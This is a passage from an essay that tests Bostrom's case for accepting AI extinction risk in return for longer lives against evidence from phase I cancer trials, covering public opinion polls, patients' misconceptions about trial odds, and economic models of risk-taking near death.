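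The phase I evidence covers only risks that patients accept for themselves. A cancer patient who accepts a 1% risk of dying from an experimental drug might refuse it if it also had a 1% chance of killing their children. Patients who join trials partly to help later patients have even less reason to want a treatment that endangers others.

Bostrom could answer that the children are mortal too and would also gain from a successful launch. That is true, but it shows only that the gamble might be good for them. Parents can accept risky surgery for their own sick child when it is in the child's interest, but they have no authority to accept it for the neighbours' children.

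### What surveys have asked

No known survey asks people directly what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much longer life. Häggström guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% risk and think the question mad. A reader of his essay replied that they would accept 1% for lives of a thousand years, would think seriously about 20%, and would not assume they knew how a referendum would turn out. Neither had data, but several polls have asked about either extinction risk or longer life.

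Living forever in good health is popular when it has no drawbacks. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, describes a series of online polls of Americans, each with a few hundred respondents. When asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the freedom to change their minds, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were unsure. But only 6% thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it would be a bad idea.

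If both results hold for the whole population, at least 41% of Americans would like to live forever and also think building superintelligence is a bad idea. They may not see the two as connected, because in mid-2025 only 25% of respondents believed that AI of this kind would ever be possible, and the question about building it did not mention longer life.

People also seem unwilling to give up much for extra years. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, only a third would give up alcohol forever to gain ten healthy years, and 64% would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed freedom from physical and mental decline. That preference fits Bostrom's emphasis on quality of life, though it doesn't show how much risk people would take to get it.

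The closest thing to a question about the trade comes from an online poll of Americans that Public First conducted for Politico in September 2026. The figures come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Of the respondents, 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity. On more advanced systems, 48% favoured a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. On competition with other countries, 43% would let the United States fall behind to make AI safer, while 37% would take risks to keep its lead. The questions did not give a probability or mention longer life.

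Many people also dislike the future that a successful launch is supposed to bring. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a nationally representative Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 US adults about the futures that AI companies hope for. In the poll, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 65% disliked the idea of a world without work, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

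Bostrom's simple model can represent some of this dislike by assigning a lower value to each year of life after the launch. If such a year were worth half as much as a year now, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%, because there would be so many more years. The formula does not cover someone who would refuse to live in that world for any length of time.

Other polls also show that Americans are worried, but the results differ on what Americans want done. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% who would push the button. The result of a world referendum would probably depend heavily on its wording.

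There is little evidence from outside the United States. Molnár (2026), in *Egy friss felmérés szerint a magyarok valós veszélynek tartják*, reports that most Hungarians in a recent survey would support a halt to development. Nothing in the polls suggests that Häggström's condition holds in either country. The two countries together have less than 5% of the world's people, so the view of the majority is still unknown.

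### What the patient wants

A critic on LessWrong argued that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes, as if a utilitarian planner were deciding when to operate. Most people want more than a large number of good years. They also want to live in a world they can understand, and they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end.

Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but that someone else can still help by working out the trade-offs. Similarly, he said, one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. This is a fair defence of the paper as advice, but it also means that developers can't treat the paper as permission to launch. Bostrom expects the real decision to come from processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate", and thinks the practical question is how people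 with some influence should nudge those processes.

Bostrom says that concern for one's children favours a later launch, because the young lose more if it fails and can wait longer. But people also care about their parents and grandparents, who may not live to see a late launch. He thinks these concerns largely cancel out, since such care is usually mutual. In reply to the wish to understand the world, he notes that most people already don't understand how most technology works, and that AI might explain it better.

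The cancellation is plausible, at least roughly, among people who are alive now. It fails for unborn grandchildren, because a 50-year-old may care a great deal about having grandchildren one day, and no unborn grandchild can balance this with concern for a grandparent. The wish for the world not to end is similar. Bostrom concedes that this wish calls for a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, and says in the preface to the online version of his paper that this work "might never get done".

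### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom also defended his focus on the living by pointing to ordinary politics. He said that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much to living people in other countries. The critic answered that climate policy covers decades and that plans for nuclear waste cover centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these than on amenities for people alive now, and often leave debts to later generations.

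The psychological evidence is similarly mixed. Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, reports experiments he ran with Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. Most participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves some survivors, and a defender of Bostrom's approach cited this result on LessWrong. But more participants regarded it as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. A serious public debate before a world vote would presumably include such a prompt.

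Another argument from the LessWrong discussion applies Bostrom's reasoning to the past. In its example, an earlier generation has 40 years of life left on average and can try a scheme that has a 1 in 30 chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and will otherwise kill everyone. The scheme raises life expectancy to about 47 years, so it is worth trying under the simple model. Had any generation taken such a gamble, probably nobody would be alive today. Bostrom is more cautious in his later models, but he still leaves out the loss of later generations.

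Counting future people changes the results enormously. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if only the living count. The figure is ten billion if we include the ten thousand trillion people who might live on Earth in future, an estimate he takes from Bostrom's earlier work. AI Impacts calculates that Compton's limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths among the living, but at least 30 million when future people are included. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, whereas the best delay in the main example from his 2026 paper is about nine years.

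These calculations do not always favour delay. Waiting helps future people only if it makes extinction less likely overall, and other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. If Aaronson is right that AI could protect humanity from those, future people have an interest in a launch too. They would still want the risk at launch to be much lower than the living might accept for their own sake, because they gain little from an early launch and would never exist if it failed.

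Nobody can ask future people for consent, so even a unanimous vote of the living would not settle the matter for someone who thinks future people count. On the person-affecting view, a person who never exists loses nothing, and their consent isn't needed. Häggström sympathizes with giving weight to future lives, but now considers it an impractical detour in arguing for action on AI risk. He bases his demand for consent on the people who are already alive.

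## Whether patients understand the gamble they accept

A patient who joins a phase I trial because they believe the drug will probably shrink their tumour hasn't shown that they would take the same risks for the much smaller chance the trial offers. Enrolment therefore supports the descriptive claim, that people near death take long odds, only if participants know the odds. Misinformed patients' enrolment also gives the normative claim little support, because a choice based on a false belief is poor evidence of what a well-informed person would choose.

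### Misconception, misestimation and hope

In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, with Loren Roth and Charles Lidz, reported that many participants in psychiatric research assumed a study had the same goal as ordinary treatment, which is to do what is best for the individual patient. They called this mistake the therapeutic misconception.

One of the studies was a drug trial that assigned treatments at random. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the patients could explain random assignment in theory but did not apply it to themselves. One said "I hope it isn't by chance" and thought each participant would probably get the medication they needed. For a later paper, which *In the Literature* (2017) summarises, Appelbaum's group interviewed 88 psychiatric patients immediately after they consented. The patients had little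 time to forget what the researchers had told them, so poor memory is unlikely to explain the confusion.

Other writers then used the term for almost any misunderstanding about research. *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) separates the possible mistakes with a hypothetical case of three people with advanced colon cancer who want to join the same phase I trial, whose investigator puts the chance of benefit at 5%.

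- Mark thinks the trial is meant to shrink his tumour and that the doctors will make decisions in his best interests. He has the therapeutic misconception. He also puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more.
- Susan knows that the trial is looking for the highest safe dose, and that her own dose may be too low to work or high enough to harm her. But she also puts her chance of benefit at about 30% and calls the trial low-risk. Her mistake is therapeutic misestimation, a wrong estimate of the chance of benefit or harm.
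- Thomas knows both the purpose and the odds, and hopes to be "one of the 5%". He has made no mistake.

Horng and Grady think an ethics board should rarely tolerate Mark's mistake, because he is agreeing to something other than what will happen to him. In ordinary treatment, a doctor can adjust the dose to suit the patient, but this isn't allowed in a phase I trial. Horng and Grady are more lenient towards Susan, whose mistake is a wrong estimate. Such a mistake matters most when it is large or concerns something the patient especially values, as when a cellist expects a 10% chance of hearing loss and the true figure is 90%.

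A patient can also know the trial's purpose and overall odds, yet believe their own chances are better than everyone else's. Researchers call this unrealistic optimism. Unlike Thomas's hope, it is a belief about the facts. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and Sisk and Kodish propose in *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials* that all these errors lie on a continuum.

These mistakes rank differently in importance for the comparison with AI than they do for an ethics board. A patient who misunderstands what a trial is for can still judge its risks and benefits correctly, and their decision then shows what risks they will take. Misestimation and unrealistic optimism damage the comparison more, because a patient who has the odds wrong thinks they are accepting a different gamble from the one on offer.

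### What patients think the trial is for

In an early survey, *Perceptions of cancer patients and their physicians involved in phase I trials* (1995), Christopher Daugherty and colleagues questioned 27 of 30 consecutive cancer patients who had agreed to join a phase I trial, before they received any of the drug. Of the 27, 85% had joined for a possible benefit to themselves, 11% on the advice of doctors they trusted, and 4% because of family pressure. Nobody gave helping others as the main reason. Although 93% said they understood all or most of what the researchers had told them, only nine patients (33%) could state the purpose of the trial. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but these patients understood far less than they thought.

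A later interview study by Nancy Kass and colleagues found poorer understanding. According to *False Hopes, Informed Consent* (2013), an essay in a bioethics journal, 17% of patients correctly said that the trial was testing safety and dosing, and another 17% said it was meant to cure their cancer. The doctors may have added to the confusion. They explained that phase I trials measure only safety and dose, but also called them "treatment with uncertain therapeutic effects".

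The highest estimate comes from Rebecca Pentz and colleagues, who interviewed 95 phase I patients for a 2012 study and judged that 68% had the therapeutic misconception. Fox News' *Cancer trial participants may have misconceptions* reports that 89 of the 95 got the risks or benefits wrong, and that 59 gave themselves at least a 70% chance of benefit. Pentz was surprised to find that 29 patients erred toward pessimism, thinking they would benefit less or face more risk than the rest of the group.

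A later study by the same group suggests that the 68% figure was too high. The group had asked patients whether the trial was mostly intended to help research or to help them as a person, and some may have answered with their own reason for joining. In the later study, of 98 similar patients, the group added a second question asking what patients thought the first one meant. Only 12 patients clearly believed that the trial's official purpose was to help them. Another 24 were too unsure about the questions for the researchers to classify. Even if all 24 had the misconception, the rate would be 37%, far below 68%.

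So a poorly worded question can make a patient seem badly confused when they know what the trial is for but joined for another reason. The same doubt applies to the older surveys, though less to Daugherty's, in which patients had to state the trial's purpose themselves.

### What patients expect to happen

Better-worded questions have done less to remove the evidence of misestimation. *A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1* (Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study to follow patients through a first consultation. It gave a questionnaire to 402 people on their first visit to the phase I clinic at the Royal Marsden Hospital near London, and 396 completed it. After talking to the clinical team, 301 of these patients filled in a second questionnaire in private.

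| What patients said | Before the consultation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| My tumour will shrink | 43% | 47% |
| My tumour will stay the same | 6% | 11% |
| I don't know what my tumour will do | 51% | 41% |
| I will have severe side effects | 11% | 7% |
| I will have to visit the hospital weekly | 50% | 93% |
| I am willing to join a trial | 72% | 84% |

After the consultation, patients knew much better how often they would have to come to hospital, but they were no less hopeful about their tumours. On the second questionnaire, 14% said they expected the trial to cure them, 49% said they didn't, and 37% did not know. The researchers had left this question off the first questionnaire because they thought it too sensitive to ask before patients had met the oncologist.

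The consultation looks slightly harmful when "don't know" answers are counted, because the share of patients who expected shrinkage rose from 43% to 47% as many people moved out of that group. Some of them moved to less hopeful answers, and among patients who made a prediction, the share who expected shrinkage fell from 87% to 80%. Nearly a hundred patients did not return the second questionnaire, so even this small improvement may come from a change in who answered. Either way, the share who expected shrinkage was more than twice the recent response rate in trials of this kind.

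Patients' motives in London resembled those in the earlier American survey. Of the patients who ranked shrinking the tumour, 84% gave it the top rank, compared with 56% for having no other treatment and 38% for helping others. Patients could give several reasons the top rank, so they could rank helping others just as highly as shrinking the tumour.

Patients' answers are even higher when researchers ask for a number. Kevin Weinfurt, a psychologist at Duke University, led a survey of 260 patients who were entering phase I trials. Duke Health's *Patients Overly Optimistic about Phase I Clinical Trials* reports that a large share gave themselves an 80% to 100% chance of benefit. The most common answer was 50%, which nearly a quarter of patients chose. Weinfurt suggested that some of them reasoned that the treatment would either work or not, while others had never thought about their chances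 in numbers and picked the middle of the scale. Either way, these patients may not have estimated their chances.

Patients outside trials also hope for too much. *Expectations concerning cancer treatment* compares patients' and oncologists' expectations of ordinary treatment for advanced, inoperable lung cancer. It found that 58% of the patients rated the chance of a cure as very high, but only 6% of the oncologists did. The treatment was not experimental, so the patients did not have to understand the purpose of an experiment. Much of the overestimation in phase I trials may therefore come from being very ill, and clearer explanations of research might not remove it.

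### Whether a high number is a belief

A patient who gives their chance of benefiting as "80%" may be estimating it or saying that they intend to get better. Sulmasy, Astrow and colleagues (2010), in *The culture of faith and hope*, asked 45 patients in early-phase trials to explain their answers. The median expectation of benefit was between 50% and 80%, depending on how the question was worded. Many of the patients said doctors had told them few people would benefit, and they seemed to understand how uncertain the research was.

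Their reasons had little to do with the evidence for the drug. Some believed that positive thoughts and words would improve their chances. Others spoke of cancer as a battle, or of faith in God or science. Many described a cultural expectation that patients be optimistic, and joining a trial was a way to meet it. Patients in more distress were less likely to say that optimism would help (50%, compared with 84% of the others). Neal Meropol, an oncologist who worked on the study, argues in *Expert Point of View* that patients asked "What is the chance you will benefit?" may not be estimating the chance for people in general.

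If that is right, patients' answers should change with the question. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*. They randomly divided 171 patients in phase I and II trials, who had consented but not yet received the drug, into three groups. The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* gives the wording of the questions. One group said how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that the therapy would control their cancer. Another said how many out of 100 participants could expect the therapy to control their cancer. The third group answered the confidence question, discussed it with the interviewer, and then answered the question about 100 participants.

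The average was 64 for confidence and 43 for the number out of 100. So the average answer was about 21 points higher when the question invited patients to talk about themselves. The researchers had expected the third group's answers to be lower still, because the discussion would already have given those patients a chance to express their hope. The group's average was 52, though the difference from 43 could be due to chance.

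An average of 43 out of 100 is still far too high for tumour responses. Patients might count a tumour that stops growing as controlled, while response rates leave out such cases, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Patients who knew less about research also gave higher answers to both questions, which suggests that some of the error came from ignorance. The experiment partly supports both readings, since optimism inflates patients' estimates for themselves, and they also overestimate how well the treatment works for others.

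Lynn Jansen, a bioethicist, doubts that the optimism is harmless. Her group surveyed 72 patients in early-phase trials in New York, most of whom said they understood that the trials' purpose was to gain knowledge. The questionnaire, described in The ASCO Post's *‘Unrealistic Optimism’ Poses Ethical Challenges, May Affect Informed Consent Process*, asked patients to compare their chances with those of others in the same trial. A majority thought they were more likely than the others to have their cancer controlled and to gain a health benefit, and less likely to be harmed by the drug.

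This method doesn't require knowing the true odds, because most of the people in a trial cannot have a better chance than the typical participant. Jansen thinks the bias may stop patients from applying what they know to themselves. Jimmie Holland, a psychiatrist who worked with cancer patients, replied in the same article that people facing tremendous odds often change what they hear to keep some hope, and that it is unhealthy to treat this as abnormal. Both can be right, because a belief that helps someone live with cancer can also make them a poor judge of a trial.

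Evidence from longer interviews mostly suggests that patients understand the gamble. Escritt, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials*, reviewed 13 studies with 328 participants. In every study the main reason for joining was hope of benefit, and altruism came second where it appeared. The reviewers concluded that what patients said more often reflected a gap between hope and expectation than a failure to understand. Patients felt that they should stay positive, try everything and trust the experts.

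Some of the interviews don't fit this conclusion well. A patient in a Dutch study from 1984 reasoned that "the doctors would not advise this treatment if it were not effective". The patient was inferring that the drug worked, which would be reasonable if the doctor were offering ordinary treatment. Some participants in other studies saw no risk at all in taking part. The review also covers only people who joined, and those who understood the odds and chose not to join might have spoken differently.

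Doctors and nurses sometimes go along with patients' hopes. In *Nothing to lose*, an interview study of cancer trials that did not aim at a cure, professionals admitted to accepting a "degree of false hope" and always wanted to have something else to offer. Heynemann and colleagues describe an audit of requests at one US centre to admit patients who did not meet the entry rules for phase I trials. By far the most common reason was that the patient might benefit from the treatment. If investigators also think of a trial as treatment, patients are not solely to blame for the misunderstanding.

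### Would they still join if they knew?

The essay on false hopes argues that most dying patients would not spend their remaining time in a trial unless they thought it might help them. One professional in *Nothing to lose* also doubted that people would join phase I trials without some hope of living longer, however well staff briefed them. Neither claim shows that patients need a false belief to join. Thomas, in Horng and Grady's example, understands that he has a 5% chance of benefit and wants to join because of it.

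In *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017), Appelbaum and colleagues randomly assigned people to different explanations of a hypothetical trial and taught some of them how research differs from ordinary care. According to PsychiatryOnline, the teaching reduced the misconception without making people less willing to take part. The London figures are consistent with this, since willingness to join rose after a consultation in which patients learned how many hospital visits they would have to make.

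This is the best evidence that enrolment does not depend on misunderstanding a trial's purpose, but it is weaker evidence that enrolment does not depend on misjudging the odds. The participants only imagined joining a trial, so they gave up nothing. The teaching also covered the nature of research rather than the odds, and misjudging the odds is the error that would most distort a patient's choice. The London consultation left expectations of tumour shrinkage about as high as before.

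A simple example shows how much a wrong estimate could matter. Let p be the chance of a response and G the number of months of life that a response adds. Let c be the burden of the trial, measured as the number of months of ordinary life a patient would give up to avoid it. Let r be the risk of treatment-related death, and L the number of months the patient would otherwise have. The value of joining, in months, is then roughly

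p · G − c − r · L

Suppose a patient has ten months left without the trial, a response to the treatment would add eight months, and the risk of treatment-related death is 1%. The ten months and the 1% are close to the figures from phase I trials, but the eight months are an assumption, probably a generous one. The patient believes the chance of a response is 50%, but it is really 15%.

| Burden of the trial | Value if the chance were 50% | Value at the true 15% | Highest risk of death worth taking at 50% | Highest risk of death worth taking at 15% |
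|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | +3.4 months | +0.6 months | 35% | 7% |
| One month | +2.9 months | +0.1 months | 30% | 2% |
| Two months | +1.9 months | −0.9 months | 20% | none |

The mistake adds 2.8 months to the apparent value of joining in every row, but it changes the decision only in the last row. Patients who don't mind hospital visits and side effects very much would be better off joining at either probability. Those who mind them more would be better off not joining, but the wrong estimate makes joining look worthwhile.

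The two columns on the right matter more for the comparison with AI. A patient who finds the trial a one-month burden and believes the 50% figure would accept a 30% risk of dying from the drug. If she knew the true odds, she would accept only a 2% risk. An observer who saw her accept the 30% risk and assumed she knew the true odds would wrongly conclude that she cared little about her remaining months.

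The example assumes that patients act on the numbers they give to interviewers. If Sulmasy and colleagues are right, a patient may say 50%, privately expect closer to 15%, and base her decision on the lower number. Her choice would then be good evidence of the risks she will knowingly take. The surveys cannot show which number patients act on, because they record what patients say and not what would have made them refuse.

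### Trials that do aim at benefit

Heynemann and colleagues argue that phase I trials now offer patients more than they did when Daugherty's patients enrolled. Much of the literature on misconception assumes that these trials offer patients almost nothing, which was a fair description then. Some modern trials recruit only patients whose tumours carry the molecule that the drug targets. In the phase I trials of two lung cancer drugs, crizotinib and osimertinib, 61% and 52% of patients responded, so a patient in either trial could reasonably have expected their tumour to shrink.

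Phase I trials used to end once researchers had chosen a dose by testing the drug in 20 or 30 people. Many trials now enrol a further group of patients at that dose, often with one type of cancer, partly to see how well the drug works. Heynemann and colleagues cite an analysis of phase I trials of targeted drugs from 2015 to 2018, in which the response rate was 12.1% in trials with such groups and 3.8% in trials without them.

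In some cancers, doctors now recommend phase I trials as treatment. Filippini, Sanchez and colleagues found higher response rates in phase I trials than standard therapies achieve in patients whose cancer has returned or spread after earlier treatment (*Clinical landscape for patients with head and neck cancers*). They call these trials especially promising for patients who have already had several treatments.

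Heynemann and colleagues conclude that it may no longer be a mistake to see some research as a kind of treatment, or to expect a benefit from it. But they think the new trials make misunderstanding more likely, because the designs are harder to explain and patients may see the same doctor in the same hospital for ordinary care and the trial. Publicity adds to the problem. An oncologist in *Shifting Expectations of Novel Immunotherapy Treatments in Oncology* complained that headlines about "miracle cures" lead patients to expect that they will respond and have no side effects.

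Jonathan Kimmelman, the bioethicist who defends phase I trials for their scientific value, distinguishes between a researcher's sincere intention to help participants and whether the trial does help them, which only evidence can show. This distinction applies to old and new trials alike. For the same reason, a patient in a crizotinib trial and a patient in a trial of a failed drug may have had the same expectation of benefit, but only the crizotinib patient had good grounds for it.

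### What the AI race is for

Phase I patients who expect a cure may have mistaken a dose-finding trial for treatment. People who welcome a race to AGI because it might end disease and ageing may be making a similar mistake, though this is an inference from the cancer studies, none of which covered AI. Companies and governments are racing largely for profit and for advantage over their rivals. Cures might still follow, just as some tumours shrink in dose-finding trials.

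The purpose of a phase I trial determines what the doctors do, including the dose they give. A developer's aims in a race could likewise determine when it launches a superintelligence. Bostrom calculates the launch time that would give living people the most years of life, and his preferred plan includes a pause just before full deployment. A developer who fears that a competitor will catch up has a reason to skip the pause. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument and then supports the actual race assumes that developers will time the launch to benefit living people, much as Mark assumed that his doctors would choose the dose to benefit him.

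The parallel is weak in several places. Drug companies want profit, and patients still benefit from many of their drugs. An AI company could likewise earn a great deal from a treatment for ageing, so it might share the public's interest in developing one even if they disagree over how long to wait. A phase I trial also has a written protocol with a stated purpose, which researchers can compare with what a patient believes, whereas the AI race has many participants with different motives. Some of them may sincerely want to cure disease, but Kimmelman's distinction applies to them too, because their launch could still be unsafe.

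It is also unclear how many people make the mistake. Few Americans in the polls described earlier thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, so most of the public has not accepted the gamble. Bostrom has accepted a version of it, but he doesn't think the people making the decision will act purely for humanity's benefit.

Misestimation is even harder to apply to AGI. Researchers can say that Susan is wrong because earlier trials show how often patients benefit. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so there is no record to check optimistic or pessimistic estimates against.

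An error about the odds might also matter less for AI than for a cancer trial, if Bostrom is right about how long people would live after a successful launch. On his figures, people live 40 more years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, so someone who believes the chance of success is 50% expects 700 years from a launch. If the chance is really 15%, the expected figure is 210 years, which is still far more than 40. The same error would change the decision only if success gave people between 80 and about 270 years. Under this simple model, an optimist's most consequential mistake would probably be about how much longer people would live after a success. Phase I patients may also misjudge the size of the benefit. In Weinfurt's survey of 260 patients, those who thought they were likely to benefit also expected the benefit to be dramatic.

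## Whether nearness of death makes people take larger risks

Dying patients may accept greater dangers than healthy people would, even when they know the odds. In *Patients' Decision-Making Process Regarding Participation in Phase I Oncology Research*, Agrawal, Grady and colleagues (2006) interviewed 163 people who had agreed to join phase I trials at five cancer centres. More than 90% said they would still take part if the drug caused serious side effects, including a 10% chance of dying. Their trials are usually far less dangerous than that. In the NCI's solid-tumour trials, the treatment killed 0.7% of patients.

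Most of the pressure these patients felt came from the disease. Three-quarters reported a moderate amount or a lot of pressure to join because their cancer was growing, compared with 9% who felt that much from their families and 7% from the investigators. For 63%, the most important information was that the drug killed cancer cells, while only 12% found information about side effects the most useful. Most knew about the alternatives but had not seriously considered them. For example, 81% had heard of hospice care, but only 6% had seriously considered it.

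The 90% figure probably overstates what patients would do. The question was hypothetical, and the interviewers asked only people who had already enrolled, which excluded patients who had turned a trial down because of its dangers. Those who had just agreed to take part also had some reason to stand by their decision, and many may have misjudged the odds of benefit.

The survey also had no comparison group. It shows that people with advanced cancer say they would take a large risk, but not that they would have refused the same risk when well. There are at least three explanations of why nearness of death might make people take larger risks, and they predict different behavior.

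### Less life to lose

The simplest explanation for why people near death would accept a larger chance of dying is that they have less life to lose. This explanation doesn't assume any change in their attitude to risk.

Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of adding two years to a person's life, a 10% chance of killing them at once, and otherwise does nothing. The chance of extra time adds 4.8 months on average. For a patient with six months left, the risk of death subtracts 0.6 months on average, so the drug gives a net gain of 4.2 months. For a healthy person with 40 years left, the same risk subtracts 48 months, so taking the drug would be a serious mistake. Both people value every month equally and want as many as possible, so they should choose differently only because the healthy person has much more to lose.

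The size of the prize matters as much as the time left. The patient with six months could accept up to an 80% risk of death for a 20% chance of two more years. If the same 20% chance could add only three months, the limit would be 10%. Bostrom's launch-now-or-never model uses the same arithmetic, with 40 years at stake and a prize of 1,400 years.

### The health stock model

Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average result, and risk-seeking if they prefer the gamble. *Treatment Choices by Seriously Ill Patients* (Gaskin, Kong and colleagues, 1998) starts from the puzzle that most patients are risk-averse, yet people with life-threatening conditions often seem to choose high-risk treatments.

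Their model depends on a patient's relative health stock, which is the number of quality-adjusted years the patient expects after a diagnosis divided by the number they expected before it. A quality-adjusted year is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that is worth the same. The model predicts that risk-averse patients will start to behave like risk-seekers as this ratio falls.

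Suppose two patients with the same cancer each expect one more quality-adjusted year. The first is 62 and expected 20 such years before the diagnosis, so her relative health stock is 5%. The second is 88 and expected four, so his is 25%. A doctor offers each of them a treatment with a 25% chance of three quality-adjusted years and a 75% chance of immediate death. The treatment gives nine quality-adjusted months on average, three fewer than they expect without it. If only the time left mattered, both should refuse. The health stock model predicts that the 62-year-old is more likely to accept, because she has lost a larger share of the life she expected.

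Gaskin and colleagues hoped the model would also help doctors understand why other seriously ill patients forgo treatment altogether. They had in mind insurers and state legislatures too, who wanted to know which patients would take up coverage for risky treatments.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose between risks. In this theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to take risks when choosing between losses.

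*Where There's Hope, There's Life* (Clarke and Oakley, 2024) recounts the best-known experiment. Two groups of participants had to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600 people, and both had the same options in different words. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. The other group could let 400 people die for certain or take a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, and 78% chose the gamble.

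In *Can Prospect Theory Explain Risk-Seeking Behavior by Terminally Ill Patients?*, Rasiel, Weinfurt and Schulman (2005) use prospect theory to argue that a patient's treatment choice depends heavily on what state of health they take as the reference point. A patient who still measures from the life they expected before the diagnosis will see every option as a loss, and may gamble to avoid most of that loss.

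Suppose that before her diagnosis, a patient expected to live 18 more years. Standard treatment would now give her two years for certain. An experimental drug offers a 10% chance of 14 years and a 90% chance of six months, or 1.85 years on average. Suppose also that a loss or gain feels as large as the square root of the number of years lost or gained, so each further year matters less than the one before.

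| She measures from | Two certain years feel like | The experimental drug feels like | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 years she used to expect | a loss of 4.00 | a loss of 3.97 | the drug |
| The two years she expects now | no change | a loss of 0.76 | two certain years |

If the patient measures from 18 years, standard treatment means a loss of 16. The drug will probably mean a loss of 17.5, which feels only slightly worse, and it gives her some chance of losing only four. Once she has come to terms with having two years, she would probably lose most of them by taking the drug. Prospect theory also holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, which would make the drug look even worse in the second row.

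Rasiel and colleagues think patients' reference points may take time to adjust after a change in diagnosis. If so, patients should be most willing to gamble soon after bad news and more cautious once they have got used to it, even though they are then closer to death.

Clarke and Oakley instead assume that an ill patient's reference point is their current health, unless something shifts it. Such a patient will take risks to avoid getting worse but will be cautious about treatments that might make them better. Hope can change this, because people who adopt a goal tend to treat it as their new reference point and see anything short of it as a loss. As evidence, Clarke and Oakley cite a study of 2.5 million golf putts, in which professionals hit the ball harder when putting for par, the expected score for the hole, than when putting for one stroke better.

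Both versions can explain why a growing tumour pushes patients towards a trial, because it threatens them with a loss from either reference point. They make different predictions about patients whose disease is stable. *Reference-Point Theory* offers a third version, in which the reference point is whatever a person can have without taking a risk. People who feel bad about that safe option give more weight to a possible improvement than to a possible decline. A patient whose only safe option is a few months of worsening health might then gamble without comparing those months with the past.

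### Testing the health stock model

Gaskin, Weinfurt and colleagues (2004), in *An exploration of relative health stock in advanced cancer patients*, tested the model on 328 people with advanced cancer who had been offered a place in a phase I trial. Unlike in Agrawal's survey, the researchers could compare patients who joined with patients who did not. They asked patients to estimate their relative health stock and the chances of benefit and harm, and to describe their attitude to risk and how much quality of life mattered to them.

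Patients who had lost more health were more likely to join. After adjustment for current quality of life, a relative health stock 10 percentage points higher was associated with 16% lower odds of joining (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.97). Odds are the chance of joining divided by the chance of declining.

The effect adds up over larger differences. If it is the same at every step, a patient whose relative health stock is 40 points lower has odds of joining that are higher by a factor of

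(1 / 0.84)⁴ ≈ 2.0

So if half of the patients with a relative health stock of 60% would join, about two-thirds of those with 20% would. The true factor could be much smaller or larger, because its confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.7.

This is the most direct evidence that a loss of expected life makes patients more willing to join a risky trial, but a correlation can't prove that the loss is the cause. Younger patients tend to have a lower relative health stock because they expected more years, but they may also join because they have young children or doctors who encourage them more. Patients who have run out of standard treatments will also have a low relative health stock, but they may join because they have few alternatives. Causation could also run the other way, because patients estimated their own relative health stock, and someone who had decided to join might have taken a gloomier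 view of the future to justify the decision.

The result also fits all three explanations. A patient with a low relative health stock usually has little time left, so a fatal side effect would take away less life. The patient is also far below the health they once had, which makes a gamble attractive under prospect theory. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need patients like the 62-year-old and the 88-year-old above, who have the same time left but have lost different amounts.

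Joining a trial is an imperfect measure of risk-taking. In the interview studies that Escritt and colleagues reviewed, participants often saw a trial as their last chance of treatment and were willing to take risks for that reason. But *Integration of palliative care into phase I oncology trials* found that some patients also valued the regular follow-up, which made them less afraid of being left without support. Joining may feel like the safe choice to such a patient. Another interview study, *Decision-making and autonomy among participants in early-phase cancer immunotherapy trials*, found that patients' experiences ranged from seeing a trial as an opportunity to seeing it as an act of desperation.

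### Imagined illness

Because researchers can't assign people different life expectancies, they can instead ask people to imagine different states of health. Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Preferences Over Health*, did this with a nationally representative US panel. Participants imagined that they were 40 and usually in perfect health, but that an illness had lowered their health on a scale where 100 was perfect health and 0 was as bad as being dead. They then chose between a treatment with a certain result and one with an equal chance of two results.

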